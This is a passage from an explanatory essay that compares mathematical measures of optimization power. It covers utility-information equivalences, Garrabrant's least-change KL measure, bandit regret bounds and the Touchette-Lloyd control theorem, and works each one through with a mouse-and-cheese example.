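As in Balsubramani's point about additive scores, only a logarithm turns powers into multiples. To prove this for an increasing $f$, take two probabilities $p$ and $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. For any $n$, there is a whole number $m$ such that $p^n$ lies between $s^m$ and $s^{m+1}$. Since $f$ is increasing, $n f(p)$ lies between $m f(s)$ and $(m+1) f(s)$, so $f(p)/f(s)$ lies between $m/n$ and $(m+1)/n$. The same argument puts $\log p / \log s$ in this interval. The interval's width, $1/n$, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the two ratios are equal. Therefore $f(p) = k \log p$ for some positive constant $k$.

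In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), Ortega and Braun allow an arbitrary constant in the addition rule and get $\alpha \log p + \beta$. Their axioms make the conversion logarithmic but leave its scale and shift free, as they are for utility functions.

The third requirement has a large effect on the rewards. With $k = 1$, our mouse's rewards are −0.223 for getting the cheese and −1.609 for missing it. The mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time has these numbers reversed, as if it wanted to miss. Both mice have an average reward of −0.500, since a system's expected reward is always minus its own entropy. Defining rewards this way makes sense if we want to infer preferences from behaviour, but we can't use it to measure how well a mouse pursues a goal that we specify independently. For this, the utilities have to come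 from somewhere else, as they do in Wentworth's version.

Under the addition rule, a gamble can also have a higher reward than its best outcome. "Cheese or no cheese" is certain to happen, so its reward is $\log 1 = 0$, which is higher than the reward of getting the cheese. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't allow this, so anyone who accepts these axioms as an account of desirability has to give up that restriction.

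Cross-entropy appears when an agent's expectations differ from what its environment does. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, an agent predicts a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It starts out expecting heads and tails equally and updates as it observes the flips. Its expected reward is minus the cross-entropy, which is the coin's entropy plus the divergence between the coin's actual probabilities and the agent's predicted ones. The divergence shrinks to zero as the agent learns the coin's bias, but the entropy stays at 0.325 nats because learning doesn't make the coin less random.

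Ortega and Braun also state a converse, that any utilities with an upper limit on a countable set of outcomes correspond to probabilities through the exponential formula. This is only true if the exponentials of the utilities also have a finite sum. In Wentworth's example, every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, so the utilities have an upper limit but their exponentials add up to infinity.

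### Doubling the utilities doubles the saving

If we give the mouse a utility of +2 for cheese and −2 for no cheese, its preferences are unchanged, but its cross-entropy falls by 1.2 nats, from 2.018 to 0.818, instead of by 0.6.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel build the target from powers of 2 instead of powers of $e$. The mouse then saves 0.6 bits, which is only 0.416 nats. They conclude that the equivalence is exact but doesn't provide a useful measure in bits. Taking the cross-entropy flips the sign of the utility function and adds a constant, so the number of bits one action saves over another is just the difference in their expected utilities. Their sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, reports negative evidence about the whole search for a Shannon-like theory of optimization.

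Wentworth's own post shows why they are right. Wentworth points out that each utility function has a family of targets, one for every positive number we could multiply the utilities by. These targets all recommend the same choices but give different numbers of bits.

Even so, Wentworth argued in the comments that compression, unlike utility alone, provides a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small. Wentworth was replying to a commenter called localdeity, who imagined a world with $2^{100}$ possible states, where somebody dislikes a random quarter of them (utility 0) and likes the rest (utility 1). Ruling out the disliked states reduces the description from 100 bits to 99.58, however much the person cares. Wentworth saw this as an advantage, because the target is large and therefore easy to hit, and satisfying this person requires very little of others.

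Wentworth's reply is a good argument for counting states, as Yudkowsky does, but the post uses a different measure, the exponential code, which doesn't give 0.42 bits. In that code, ruling out the disliked states raises expected utility from 0.75 to 1 and saves 0.25 nats. If the disliked states have utility −100 instead of 0, there are still only two levels, so the preferences are the same, but the saving is 25.25 nats.

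Localdeity also doubted that counting states measures how much effort a change takes. Suppose a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and we have ten heavy rocks. Filling the bottom row narrows down the rocks' positions as much as filling the top row, but lifting the rocks to the top takes much more work. Wentworth replied that the energy matters once we include the rest of the world, because we could have used it to shorten the description of something else. In Localdeity's last example, turning one huge stone die takes the same energy as arranging a thousand small dice, but rules out far fewer states.

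I think localdeity is right that no general law links bits to costs. We need an exchange rate to add or subtract them.

### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun make this exchange rate part of the theory. Their *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes an agent that begins with a default policy $p_0$ and pays for every departure from it. The agent chooses the policy $p$ that maximizes what they call free utility:

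$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[u] - T\, D(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

Here $T$ is the price of information, in units of utility per nat. The name comes from free energy in thermodynamics, where $T$ corresponds to temperature. The solution is again exponential, but now it multiplies the default:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{u(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_0(x')\, e^{u(x')/T}.$$

This follows from writing the free utility in terms of $p^*$, which gives $J(p) = T \ln Z - T\, D(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $p$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $p = p^*$. The agent almost always takes the best action when $T$ is close to zero, and stays close to its default when $T$ is very large. With a uniform default, $p^*$ has the same form as the maximum entropy policies behind MEG, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. Developers use the same kind of divergence penalty to keep a language model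 close to its base model during training.

The mouse's default is a coin toss. Suppose information costs one unit of utility per bit:

| Chance of cheese | Expected utility | Divergence from default | Free utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.278 bits | 0.322 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.531 bits | 0.269 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

With this penalty per bit, the best policy is to go to the correct side exactly 80% of the time. Perfect accuracy is no better than tossing a coin, because the penalty for the information cancels out the extra cheese the mouse can expect. If the penalty were smaller, the best policy would be more accurate. Varying the penalty gives a curve of the highest expected utility for each amount of information. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) compares this curve to the rate-distortion curve in information theory, which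 shows the fewest bits needed to transmit a signal with a given amount of error.

With a fixed conversion rate between utility and bits, the scale of the utilities is no longer arbitrary. If we double them to +2 and −2 and keep the rate at one unit of utility per bit, the best policy gets the cheese 94.1% of the time. This is a good reply to the scale problem, as long as something outside the utility function fixes the rate. If we double the rate along with the utilities, the best policy goes back to getting the cheese 80% of the time.

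Ortega and Braun draw on physics, representing information by a gas particle in a box. Learning something corresponds to compressing the gas into a smaller volume, which takes work in proportion to the temperature. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) develops the same analogy, treating decision-makers as machines whose physical state changes when they compute.

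For one particle at room temperature, the minimum energy is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. A gram of hard cheese contains roughly 17,000 joules. If a mouse needed only the minimum energy for each bit, and valued cheese for its energy, it would practically never miss the cheese. A mouse's brain and senses must use far more than this minimum, but we can't calculate how much from the formula.

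The price could instead come from search effort. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that draws options at random until one falls within its target. If the target has probability $P$, the search takes $1/P$ draws on average. They require the cost to vary continuously with $P$, to rise as the target shrinks, and to add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. The cost must then be proportional to $\log(1/P)$, the logarithm of the expected number of draws. If the target is everything at least as good as the outcome achieved, and the draws follow the default distribution, the cost is Yudkowsky's optimization power multiplied by a price per bit.

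But an agent that uses the same resources for each draw uses more for each additional bit. One bit takes two draws on average, and ten bits take 1,024. If every bit took the same resources, going from a million draws to two million would take no more than going from one to two. That might be reasonable for an agent that can make many draws in parallel and cares only about time, but it is not true of search in general.

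Ortega and colleagues don't think an agent can work out the exchange rate between utility and information for itself. Calculating the resources that thinking uses takes more thinking, whose resources must also be calculated, and so on without end. In their account, the agent tries to maximize utility until it runs out of resources, and to an outside observer its behaviour looks like a trade-off between utility and information. Ortega and colleagues assume that one number can summarize all the limits on the agent's deliberation.

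An observer can estimate that number from behaviour, but only relative to the utilities. Our mouse is equally consistent with utilities of ±1 at a price of 1 per bit and utilities of ±2 at a price of 2 per bit. Dividing the gain in expected utility by the price gives 0.6 bits either way, so this ratio doesn't depend on the scale. In fact, whenever a policy has the exponential form, the ratio is equal to the sum of the two divergences between the policy and the default:

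$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[u]}{T} = D(p \,\|\, p_0) + D(p_0 \,\|\, p).$$

For the mouse, that is 0.278 + 0.322 = 0.6 bits. The right-hand side no longer contains the utilities, so we can calculate it without knowing what the mouse wants. The mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time also gets 0.6 bits, and only the negative fitted conversion factor between utility and bits shows that it is avoiding the cheese. For a mouse that never misses, the fitted factor is zero and the score is infinite.

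## Garrabrant's least-change measure and the limits on any measure

Yudkowsky's optimization power ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and Wentworth's saving doubles when we double the utilities. In 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure without either fault. They followed the example of Shannon, who turned the vague word "information" into a quantity with a unit. Their paper, *Optimisation Measures*, lists properties that a measure of optimization should have and works out which formulas have them.

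A measure here takes three inputs: the default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that the agent's action achieves, and a utility function $u$ over finitely many outcomes. There are six formal requirements:

1. **Continuity.** A small change in any input changes the score only slightly.
2. **Invariance to scale.** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, \alpha u) = \mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ for every $\alpha > 0$.
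3. **Invariance to shift.** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u + \beta) = \mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ for every $\beta$.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = 0$ whenever $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] = \mathbb{E}_p[u]$.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) > \mathrm{OP}(p, p_b, u)$ whenever $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] > \mathbb{E}_{p_b}[u]$.
6. **Linearity.** $\mathrm{OP}(p, \lambda p_a + (1-\lambda) p_b, u) = \lambda\,\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OP}(p, p_b, u)$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

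Requirements 4 and 5 together make the score positive when expected utility rises above the default and negative when it falls below. Linearity holds exactly when the score is an average of scores for single outcomes, just as Shannon entropy is an average of surprises.

The seventh requirement, which is informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if, for example, we can change the score by adding a terrible outcome that never happens. It is interesting if it might lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, and a measure that only restates expected utility fails this test.

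Taken literally, the six formal requirements contradict each other. If we keep halving all the utilities, the score stays the same by invariance to scale. In the limit every outcome has utility 0, so expected utility can't change and the score must be 0. By continuity, the score was 0 from the start for every agent, which violates strict monotonicity. Excluding utility functions that give every outcome the same value removes the contradiction.

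### Expected utility in disguise

Proposition 1 of the post characterizes every measure that meets all six requirements. The proof takes four steps:

1. By linearity, the score is the average under $p_a$ of some number $v(x)$ for each outcome $x$. This number is the score of an action that brings about $x$ for certain.
2. By the two invariances, $v$ depends only on the agent's preferences, and not on which of the equivalent utility functions we use to express them.
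3. By strict monotonicity, averages of $v$ rank all distributions in the same order as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the basis of expected utility theory, implies that $v$ must then be $u$ multiplied by a positive constant and shifted.
4. By requirement 4, the average of $v$ under the default is zero, which determines the shift.

We can write the result as

$$\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]}{s(p, u)},$$

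where $s$ is positive, ignores shifts of the utilities, and doubles when they double. Conversely, any continuous $s$ of this kind gives a measure that meets all six requirements.

That leaves only the unit to choose. The post's example divides by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes, but this makes the score negative for anyone who prefers the second outcome to the first. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities avoids this problem and gives our mouse 0.6/2 = 0.3. But adding an outcome with utility −1,000 that never happens lowers the score to 0.0006, which is weird in the sense above. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the default gives the mouse 0.6, and impossible outcomes make no difference. However, the score is undefined if the default is certain to produce one particular outcome.

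MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposition moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet the six requirements and also be interesting. They don't claim a proof, because $s$ could depend on the default and the preferences in some subtle and useful way. But for a given default and given preferences, $s$ is a single number, so any two measures that meet the requirements rank agents identically and give the same ratios between their scores. The choice of $s$ can therefore matter only when we compare different tasks, such as a mouse finding cheese and a program playing chess.

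They also give reasons why the whole search might be misguided. Utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimization directly, whereas probability doesn't measure information directly. The analogy with Shannon may also favour form over substance, in which case it would be better to start from a clear use for the measure.

### The least change that would do as well

If the six requirements lead back to expected utility, the natural next step is to drop one. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping linearity.

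The idea starts from disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. An agent can cause a lot of disturbance without achieving much, so we only count the smallest disturbance that would have led to a result at least as good. The rest is wasted motion. If KL divergence measures disturbance, the score for an improvement is

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p, p_a, u) = \min_{p' :\ \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D(p \,\|\, p').$$

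The mouse has only two outcomes, so the smallest change that gets the cheese 80% of the time is the mouse's own distribution. Its score is

$$D(p \,\|\, p_a) = 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.322 \text{ bits}.$$

Other success rates give:

| Chance of cheese | Least-change score |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 80% | 0.322 bits |
| 90% | 0.737 bits |
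| 99% | 2.33 bits |
| 99.9% | 3.98 bits |
| 100% | infinite |

Once the mouse rarely misses, each tenfold reduction in misses adds about 1.66 bits, so the score has no upper limit. The order of the arguments in the divergence causes this, because misses have positive probability under the default but zero probability for a perfect mouse. With the arguments reversed, a perfect mouse would score 1 bit.

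The infinity doesn't depend on how hard the task was. If mice get the cheese 99.9% of the time by default, raising this to 99.99% scores 0.002 bits, but raising it to 100% scores infinity. A perfect mouse scores infinity for any default below 100% but 0 if the default is exactly 100%, so the measure isn't quite continuous, although the post lists continuity among its properties.

The formula above gives 0 for anything worse than the default. To cover losses, the post subtracts a second term, the smallest change that would bring the achieved distribution back to the default's expected utility:

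$$\mathrm{OP}^{-}(p, p_a, u) = \min_{p' :\ \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]} D(p_a \,\|\, p').$$

At most one of the two terms is positive. A mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time scores −0.278 bits, and one that always goes the wrong way scores −1 bit, the lowest possible score. The best possible mouse has an infinite score, compared with the default of 0.

This version treats a loss as accidental and measures how much it would take to repair. A footnote suggests that if we think the mouse is avoiding the cheese on purpose, we could instead measure the smallest change from the default that would do at least as badly. The two mice then score −0.322 bits and minus infinity, mirroring the scores for success. MacDermott and colleagues later dropped the sign in MEG, where a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as goal-directed as one that always finds it. They note that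 multiplying MEG by the sign of the change in expected utility would restore the distinction.

The measure is not linear, so it is not an average of scores for single outcomes. If a mouse is perfect on half of all days and tosses a coin on the others, it gets the cheese 75% of the time and scores 0.208 bits, whereas averaging the scores for the two kinds of day would give infinity. In the analogy with Shannon, the measure corresponds to entropy, but nothing corresponds to the surprise of a single outcome.

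### How many trials the default needs

Garrabrant's minimization also appears in the theory of multi-armed bandits, which gives it a practical meaning. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, called arms, without knowing how much each pays on average. Trying a worse arm costs money, but the player can only find out which arms are worse by trying them.

*KL-UCB-switch* (Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues, 2018) centers on the smallest KL divergence from an arm's distribution of rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, to any distribution with a mean above a given level. This quantity is Garrabrant's score for an improvement if we scale the utilities to the same range, treat the default as the arm, and set the level to the agent's expected utility.

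It determines how often the player must try a worse arm. Take any strategy that does reasonably well on every bandit problem, meaning that its number of pulls of worse arms grows more slowly than any power of the total. Over a long run of $T$ pulls, it must pull a given worse arm at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{K}$$

times, where $K$ is the divergence in nats from that arm to the best arm's mean. Suppose one arm pays out half the time and another 80% of the time, like the default mouse and ours. Then $K$ is 0.223 nats, and in a million pulls the player has to spend roughly 62 on the worse arm. If the better arm pays out 99% of the time, about 9 are enough.

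So a high score means that a few trials of the default are enough to show that it isn't as good as the agent. This is also why the score can be infinite, since a single miss proves that a mouse isn't perfect. This gives the number a use of the kind MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the search might need, but it measures how easily we can rule out the default, not what the agent had to do to succeed.

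The order of the arguments also makes sense in this setting, because the data come from the default. Bandit theory sometimes uses the reverse order. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) does so for a player who must name the best arm after a fixed number of pulls.

Garivier and colleagues also prove bounds that connect Garrabrant's score to the linear measures of Proposition 1. Let $d$ be the gain in expected utility as a share of the range from worst to best, which is 0.3 for the mouse, and let $m$ be the expected utility achieved on the scale from 0 to 1. Then, in nats,

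$$2d^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{OP}^{+} \;\le\; \frac{d}{1 - m}.$$

For the mouse the bounds are 0.18 and 1.5, and the score is 0.223. Because of the lower bound, an agent that gains a large share of the available utility can't get a tiny score. The upper bound becomes useless as success approaches certainty. A related bound shows that raising the expected utility by $\varepsilon$ on this scale raises the score by at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats, which gives a short proof that the score is strictly monotonic for improvements.

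### Three outcomes, five measures

We need a third outcome to compare the measures properly. The post's counterexample has three outcomes that are equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One agent always gets the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another gets the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2. The default's expected utility is 2.33, so the first agent does better than the default and the second does worse.

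| Measure | Middle for certain | Worst or best | Default | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | 0.585 bits | 0.792 bits | 0.723 bits | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted variant | 0 bits | 0.404 bits | 0.269 bits | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Wentworth's saving over the default | 0.667 nats | −0.333 nats | 0 | scale |
| Altair's 2012 proposal | 0.286 | −0.143 | 0 | shift |
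| Garrabrant's measure | 0.138 bits | −0.020 bits | 0 | linearity |

Optimization power ranks the agents in the wrong order. The best outcome scores 1.585 bits and the middle one only 0.585, so a half chance of the best outcome scores higher than a certainty of the middle one. Subtracting the default average, which worked for the mouse, still leaves the better agent at −0.138 and the worse one at +0.069. Continuity fails because of ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3.99 to 4, it counts as at least as good as the best, and the best outcome's score drops from 1.585 bits to 0.585.

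The utility-weighted variant is the one that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried and dropped. With $w$ as the worst outcome, the score of outcome $x$ is

$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y:\ u(y) \ge u(x)} p(y)\,\big(u(y) - u(w)\big)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big(u(y) - u(w)\big)}.$$

The middle outcome scores zero, as the cheese did for the mouse. The mouse's score rose when we added a terrible outcome that never happens, although according to the post, such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily small. As the added outcome gets worse, all the differences $u(y) - u(w)$ become nearly equal and cancel, so the variant approaches Yudkowsky's measure. In this example, the best outcome's score rises from 0.81 bits toward 1.58.

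For Garrabrant's measure we have to find the cheapest change. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) gives a formula from Honda and Takemura that reduces the problem to a search over one number, $\lambda$. With utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a required expected utility of $m$ below 1, the score in nats is

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1/(1-m)} \ \sum_i p_i \ln\big(1 - \lambda (u_i - m)\big).$$

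For the agent that gets the middle outcome, the scaled utilities are 0, 3/4 and 1, and $m$ is 3/4. The maximum is at $\lambda = 4/3$, and the distribution that does equally well with the smallest change has probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Moving a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best would therefore have been enough. Forcing the middle outcome every time is an infinite change in KL divergence, but the measure assigns the agent only 0.138 bits.

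Altair's proposal is older than the others in this group except Yudkowsky's. In 2012, in *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair wanted a measure of optimization at each moment that met two criteria. It should have the same sign as the rate of change of expected utility, and a constant positive value should mean that expected utility grows exponentially, since optimizers can use their gains to improve themselves. Altair tentatively chose

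$$\frac{\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\big|\mathbb{E}[u]\big|}.$$

*Optimisation Measures* compares a default distribution with an achieved one by replacing the rate of change with the difference in expected utility, then dividing by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. The mouse scores 0.6 if cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility 0. It scores 0.003 if the utilities are 101 and 100. If they are +1 and −1, the score is undefined because the default's expected utility is zero.

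Altair saw the problem and defended a natural zero, suggesting that we might assign zero utility to having no resources, since an optimizer in that state can't do anything. Altair acknowledged that we can't infer this zero from choices among gambles. One commenter thought the plain rate of change was good enough, because exponential growth in utility *should* take growing optimization power. Others suggested subtracting the average expected utility of the agent's options and dividing by their standard deviation. This has the form that Proposition 1 later singled out, with a random choice among the options as the default. Altair doubted that random choice is a neutral default, since a car with random steering does far more damage than a parked one.

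### Difficulty or desirability

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned requirements 4 and 5. Suppose you want to maximize your income, and you can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score. But the robbery may be much harder to pull off, so the commenter asked why we should assume that it takes less optimization power.

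One person replied that this was reasonable, but that we might only want to give credit for *useful* optimization. For example, success at robbing people isn't very impressive if you don't enjoy it and make little money from it. They added that a desirable result can be a sign that someone had many options to choose from. A difficult result is a weaker sign of this, because people don't usually aim for difficulty.

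Garrabrant's measure only partly meets the challenge. It is based on disturbance, which is closer to difficulty than to desirability, but it counts only the least disturbance that would have earned as much money, so the robber's skill has no effect on the score. Using the full divergence $D(p \,\|\, p_a)$ would include that skill, but then a mouse that reliably ran away from the cheese would score as high as one that reliably found it. Later in the discussion, a contributor to the post said that requirements 4 and 5 could probably be dropped, but that replacing them would require an argument about what the measure is for.

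### Adding up separate tasks

None of the six requirements covers what happens when an agent does two tasks. Shannon's theory has a central rule for the corresponding case, which is that the information in two independent events is the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought optimization should have a similar rule but hadn't worked out how to state it. They called sequences of tasks the most interesting direction for future work.

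One difficulty is that we must decide how much each goal matters before we can combine utilities for separate goals, whereas we can multiply independent probabilities without any such decision. Suppose our mouse has two independent trials, with an 80% chance of cheese in each. One trial alone scores 0.322 bits on Garrabrant's measure. If utility is the total amount of cheese, the pair scores 0.575 bits, less than the 0.644 bits we get by adding the separate scores. The pair scores less because the smallest equally good change makes the two results depend on each other, with a 67% chance of two pieces instead of the mouse's 64%, and a 7% chance of none instead of 4%. If the second piece is worth ten times as much as the first, the pair scores 0.40 bits, even though the mouse's behavior is the same.

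*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that if we have only a ranking, without utilities, we can't add up an agent's results over several time steps. We can only pick one of them, such as the worst or the median, and that choice is also arbitrary.

A footnote to *Optimisation Measures* suggests a rule for successive changes to the same distribution. If $p_1$ becomes $p_2$ and then $p_3$, the scores of the two steps should add up to the score of the whole:

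$$\mathrm{OP}(p_1, p_3, u) = \mathrm{OP}(p_1, p_2, u) + \mathrm{OP}(p_2, p_3, u).$$

The gain in expected utility divided by the range of utilities satisfies this rule, because the range doesn't depend on the default, but Garrabrant's measure doesn't satisfy it. Going from 50% to 90% in one step scores 0.737 bits, while going to 80% first and then to 90% scores 0.322 + 0.064 = 0.386 bits. For small improvements the score grows with the square of the gain, so smaller steps give a smaller total. A mouse that improves from 50% to 80% one percentage point at a time, with the default updated after each step, scores a total of about 0.01 bits.

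## Entropy reduction and the information it requires: the Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Every measure so far requires someone to rank the outcomes or assign them utilities. A simpler approach is to measure optimization only by the entropy a system removes from its environment, which is the uncertainty about the environment's state before the system acts minus the uncertainty afterwards. For example, a house might be at any temperature between 5 and 20 degrees at six in the morning. Within a few hours, thermostat-controlled heating will bring it close to 20 degrees, whatever the temperature was at six.

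This definition comes with a theorem about how much information steering requires. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) described feedback control as essentially a zero-sum game. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed without observing the system. They compared the controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lowers the entropy of a gas by observing its molecules. The theorem gives bits of steering the kind of practical meaning the fifth test requires, because it relates the amount of steering to the amount of observation.

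### The bound and its proof

Let $X$ be the state of the environment before the system acts, $A$ the action, and $Y$ the state afterwards. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each final state given the initial state and the action. A blind policy picks $A$ without using $X$, but it can still remove entropy. Ear plugs, for example, reduce noise without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones do need that information, because they work by playing the inverse of the sound they pick up.

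Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved that

$$H(X) - H(Y) \;\le\; B + I(X; A),$$

where $B$ is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove, starting from any distribution over initial states. The proof takes four steps:

1. Sort the cases by action. Whenever the system takes action $a$, the initial state follows some distribution $P(X \mid a)$. In these cases the system does exactly what a blind policy that always takes $a$ would do, starting from that distribution.
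2. A blind policy removes at most $B$ from any initial distribution, so $H(X \mid a) - H(Y \mid a) \le B$.
3. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le B$.
4. Knowing the action can't raise the average uncertainty about the final state, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A) \ge H(X \mid A) - B$. The entropy removed is therefore at most $H(X) - H(X \mid A) + B$, and $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ is the mutual information.

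The bound is exact when each action reduces entropy by $B$ over the cases where the system takes it, and the final state is independent of the action. If the action carries any information about the final state, the system has removed less entropy than the bound allows.

If we see a system remove more than $B$ bits, the theorem also lets us conclude that its actions depend on the initial state, even if we can't observe the actions or look inside the system.

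### The mouse meets the bound exactly

For the mouse, $X$ is the position of the cheese, $A$ is the direction the mouse takes, and $Y$ is whether it gets the cheese. The position has one bit of entropy. The mouse succeeds 80% of the time, so the outcome has 0.722 bits of entropy, and the mouse has removed 0.278 bits.

A blind mouse can't remove any entropy. If it always goes left, it gets the cheese exactly when the cheese is on the left, so the outcome is as uncertain as the position was. Tossing a coin can only add uncertainty, so $B$ is zero. The mutual information between the mouse's move and the cheese's position is 0.278 bits, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

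Touchette and Lloyd work through the same case in another form. Their controller can flip a bit or leave it alone, and its sensor misreads the bit with some fixed probability, which would be 20% for the mouse. The controller reaches the bound if the bit starts out completely uncertain, or if the sensor is always right or always wrong. Otherwise it uses more information than the entropy it removes. Suppose the cheese is on the left 70% of the time, and the mouse still goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The cheese's position now has 0.881 bits of entropy, and the mouse removes 0.159 bits, but its move carries 0.236 bits of information about the position.

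A controller can also waste information by reacting too strongly. In another of their examples, a controller measures how far a quantity is from its target and then adjusts the quantity. Suppose the true error and the measurement noise are independent and both follow normal distributions with variance 1. The measurement then carries half a bit of information about the error. If the controller subtracts the whole measurement, the true error cancels out but noise of the same variance replaces it, so the entropy stays the same. If it subtracts half the measurement, the variance falls to 1/2 and the entropy falls by half a bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

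In chaotic systems $B$ can be negative. If every available action doubles small differences, the entropy rises by one bit per step under a blind policy. Keeping the entropy constant then takes at least one bit of observation per step.

### A five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, uses a game with more possible states. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and you enter a string of your own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. Your aim is to make the output as predictable as possible.

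If you can't see any of the computer's string, you can do no better than enter the same string every time, say 11111. The computer then outputs 00000 in two cases out of 32 and never outputs 11111, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. If you can see the first few digits, you can copy them and enter ones for the rest:

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees |
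|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |

The last column subtracts $B$ from the entropy removed. $B$ is 1 bit here because of one special starting distribution. If the computer picks either 00000 or 11111 with equal chance and you always enter 11111, the output is certain to be 00000, so you remove a whole bit of entropy without looking at the computer's pick.

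The zero-sum description doesn't hold for each digit separately. Seeing five digits instead of four removes 2.83 more bits of entropy, although the fifth digit provides only one more bit of information. The theorem limits the total reduction, and seeing the early digits removes so little entropy that the total stays within the limit.

The guarantee can also be weak. A player who sees four digits has 4 bits of information, but from the output alone we can infer only 1.17 bits. If we can also see what the player enters, we can use $H(Y \mid A)$ in place of $H(Y)$, which raises the guarantee to just over 3 bits. But in that case we could probably work out the mutual information directly. A better method is to change the initial distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player matches every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so we can infer at least 3 bits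 of information.

Having information doesn't guarantee success either. A player who sees the whole string and enters its exact opposite has five bits of information but never gets a match, and so removes no entropy.

### The baseline and the password

The inequality would be false if it compared a system with the best blind policy starting from the *same* initial distribution, though that comparison would seem more natural. A harsher version of the game is a counterexample. A match still produces 00000, but after a mismatch the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random.

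Suppose the computer picks between two strings with equal chance, and you can see which. With this one bit of information, you match every time and remove the full bit of entropy. Without it, the best you can do is enter one of the two strings and match half the time, which leaves the output with 3.48 bits of entropy. The one bit of information therefore makes the output's entropy 3.48 bits lower than the best blind strategy does.

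Touchette and Lloyd's baseline avoids this problem because it includes every initial distribution, even one where the computer always picks the same string. A blind player who enters that string starts and ends with no uncertainty. No blind player can reduce uncertainty in this version, so $B$ is 0, and removing one bit of uncertainty takes at least one bit of information.

John Wentworth asked a similar question: how many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock? Wentworth imagined giving a system a random goal and letting it act on its environment, and measured optimization by how many bits we can learn about the goal from the outcome when the system uses the best possible policy. This measure is modelled on the capacity of a communication channel, with the goal as the message. Wentworth conjectured that observing $N$ more bits could add at most $N$ bits of optimization.

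The conjecture holds in the simplest case. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a coin toss and 1 if it differs. The system has no influence on the outcome unless it can see the coin. If it sees the coin, it can choose either outcome, so one bit of observation allows one bit of optimization.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the password's 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimization.

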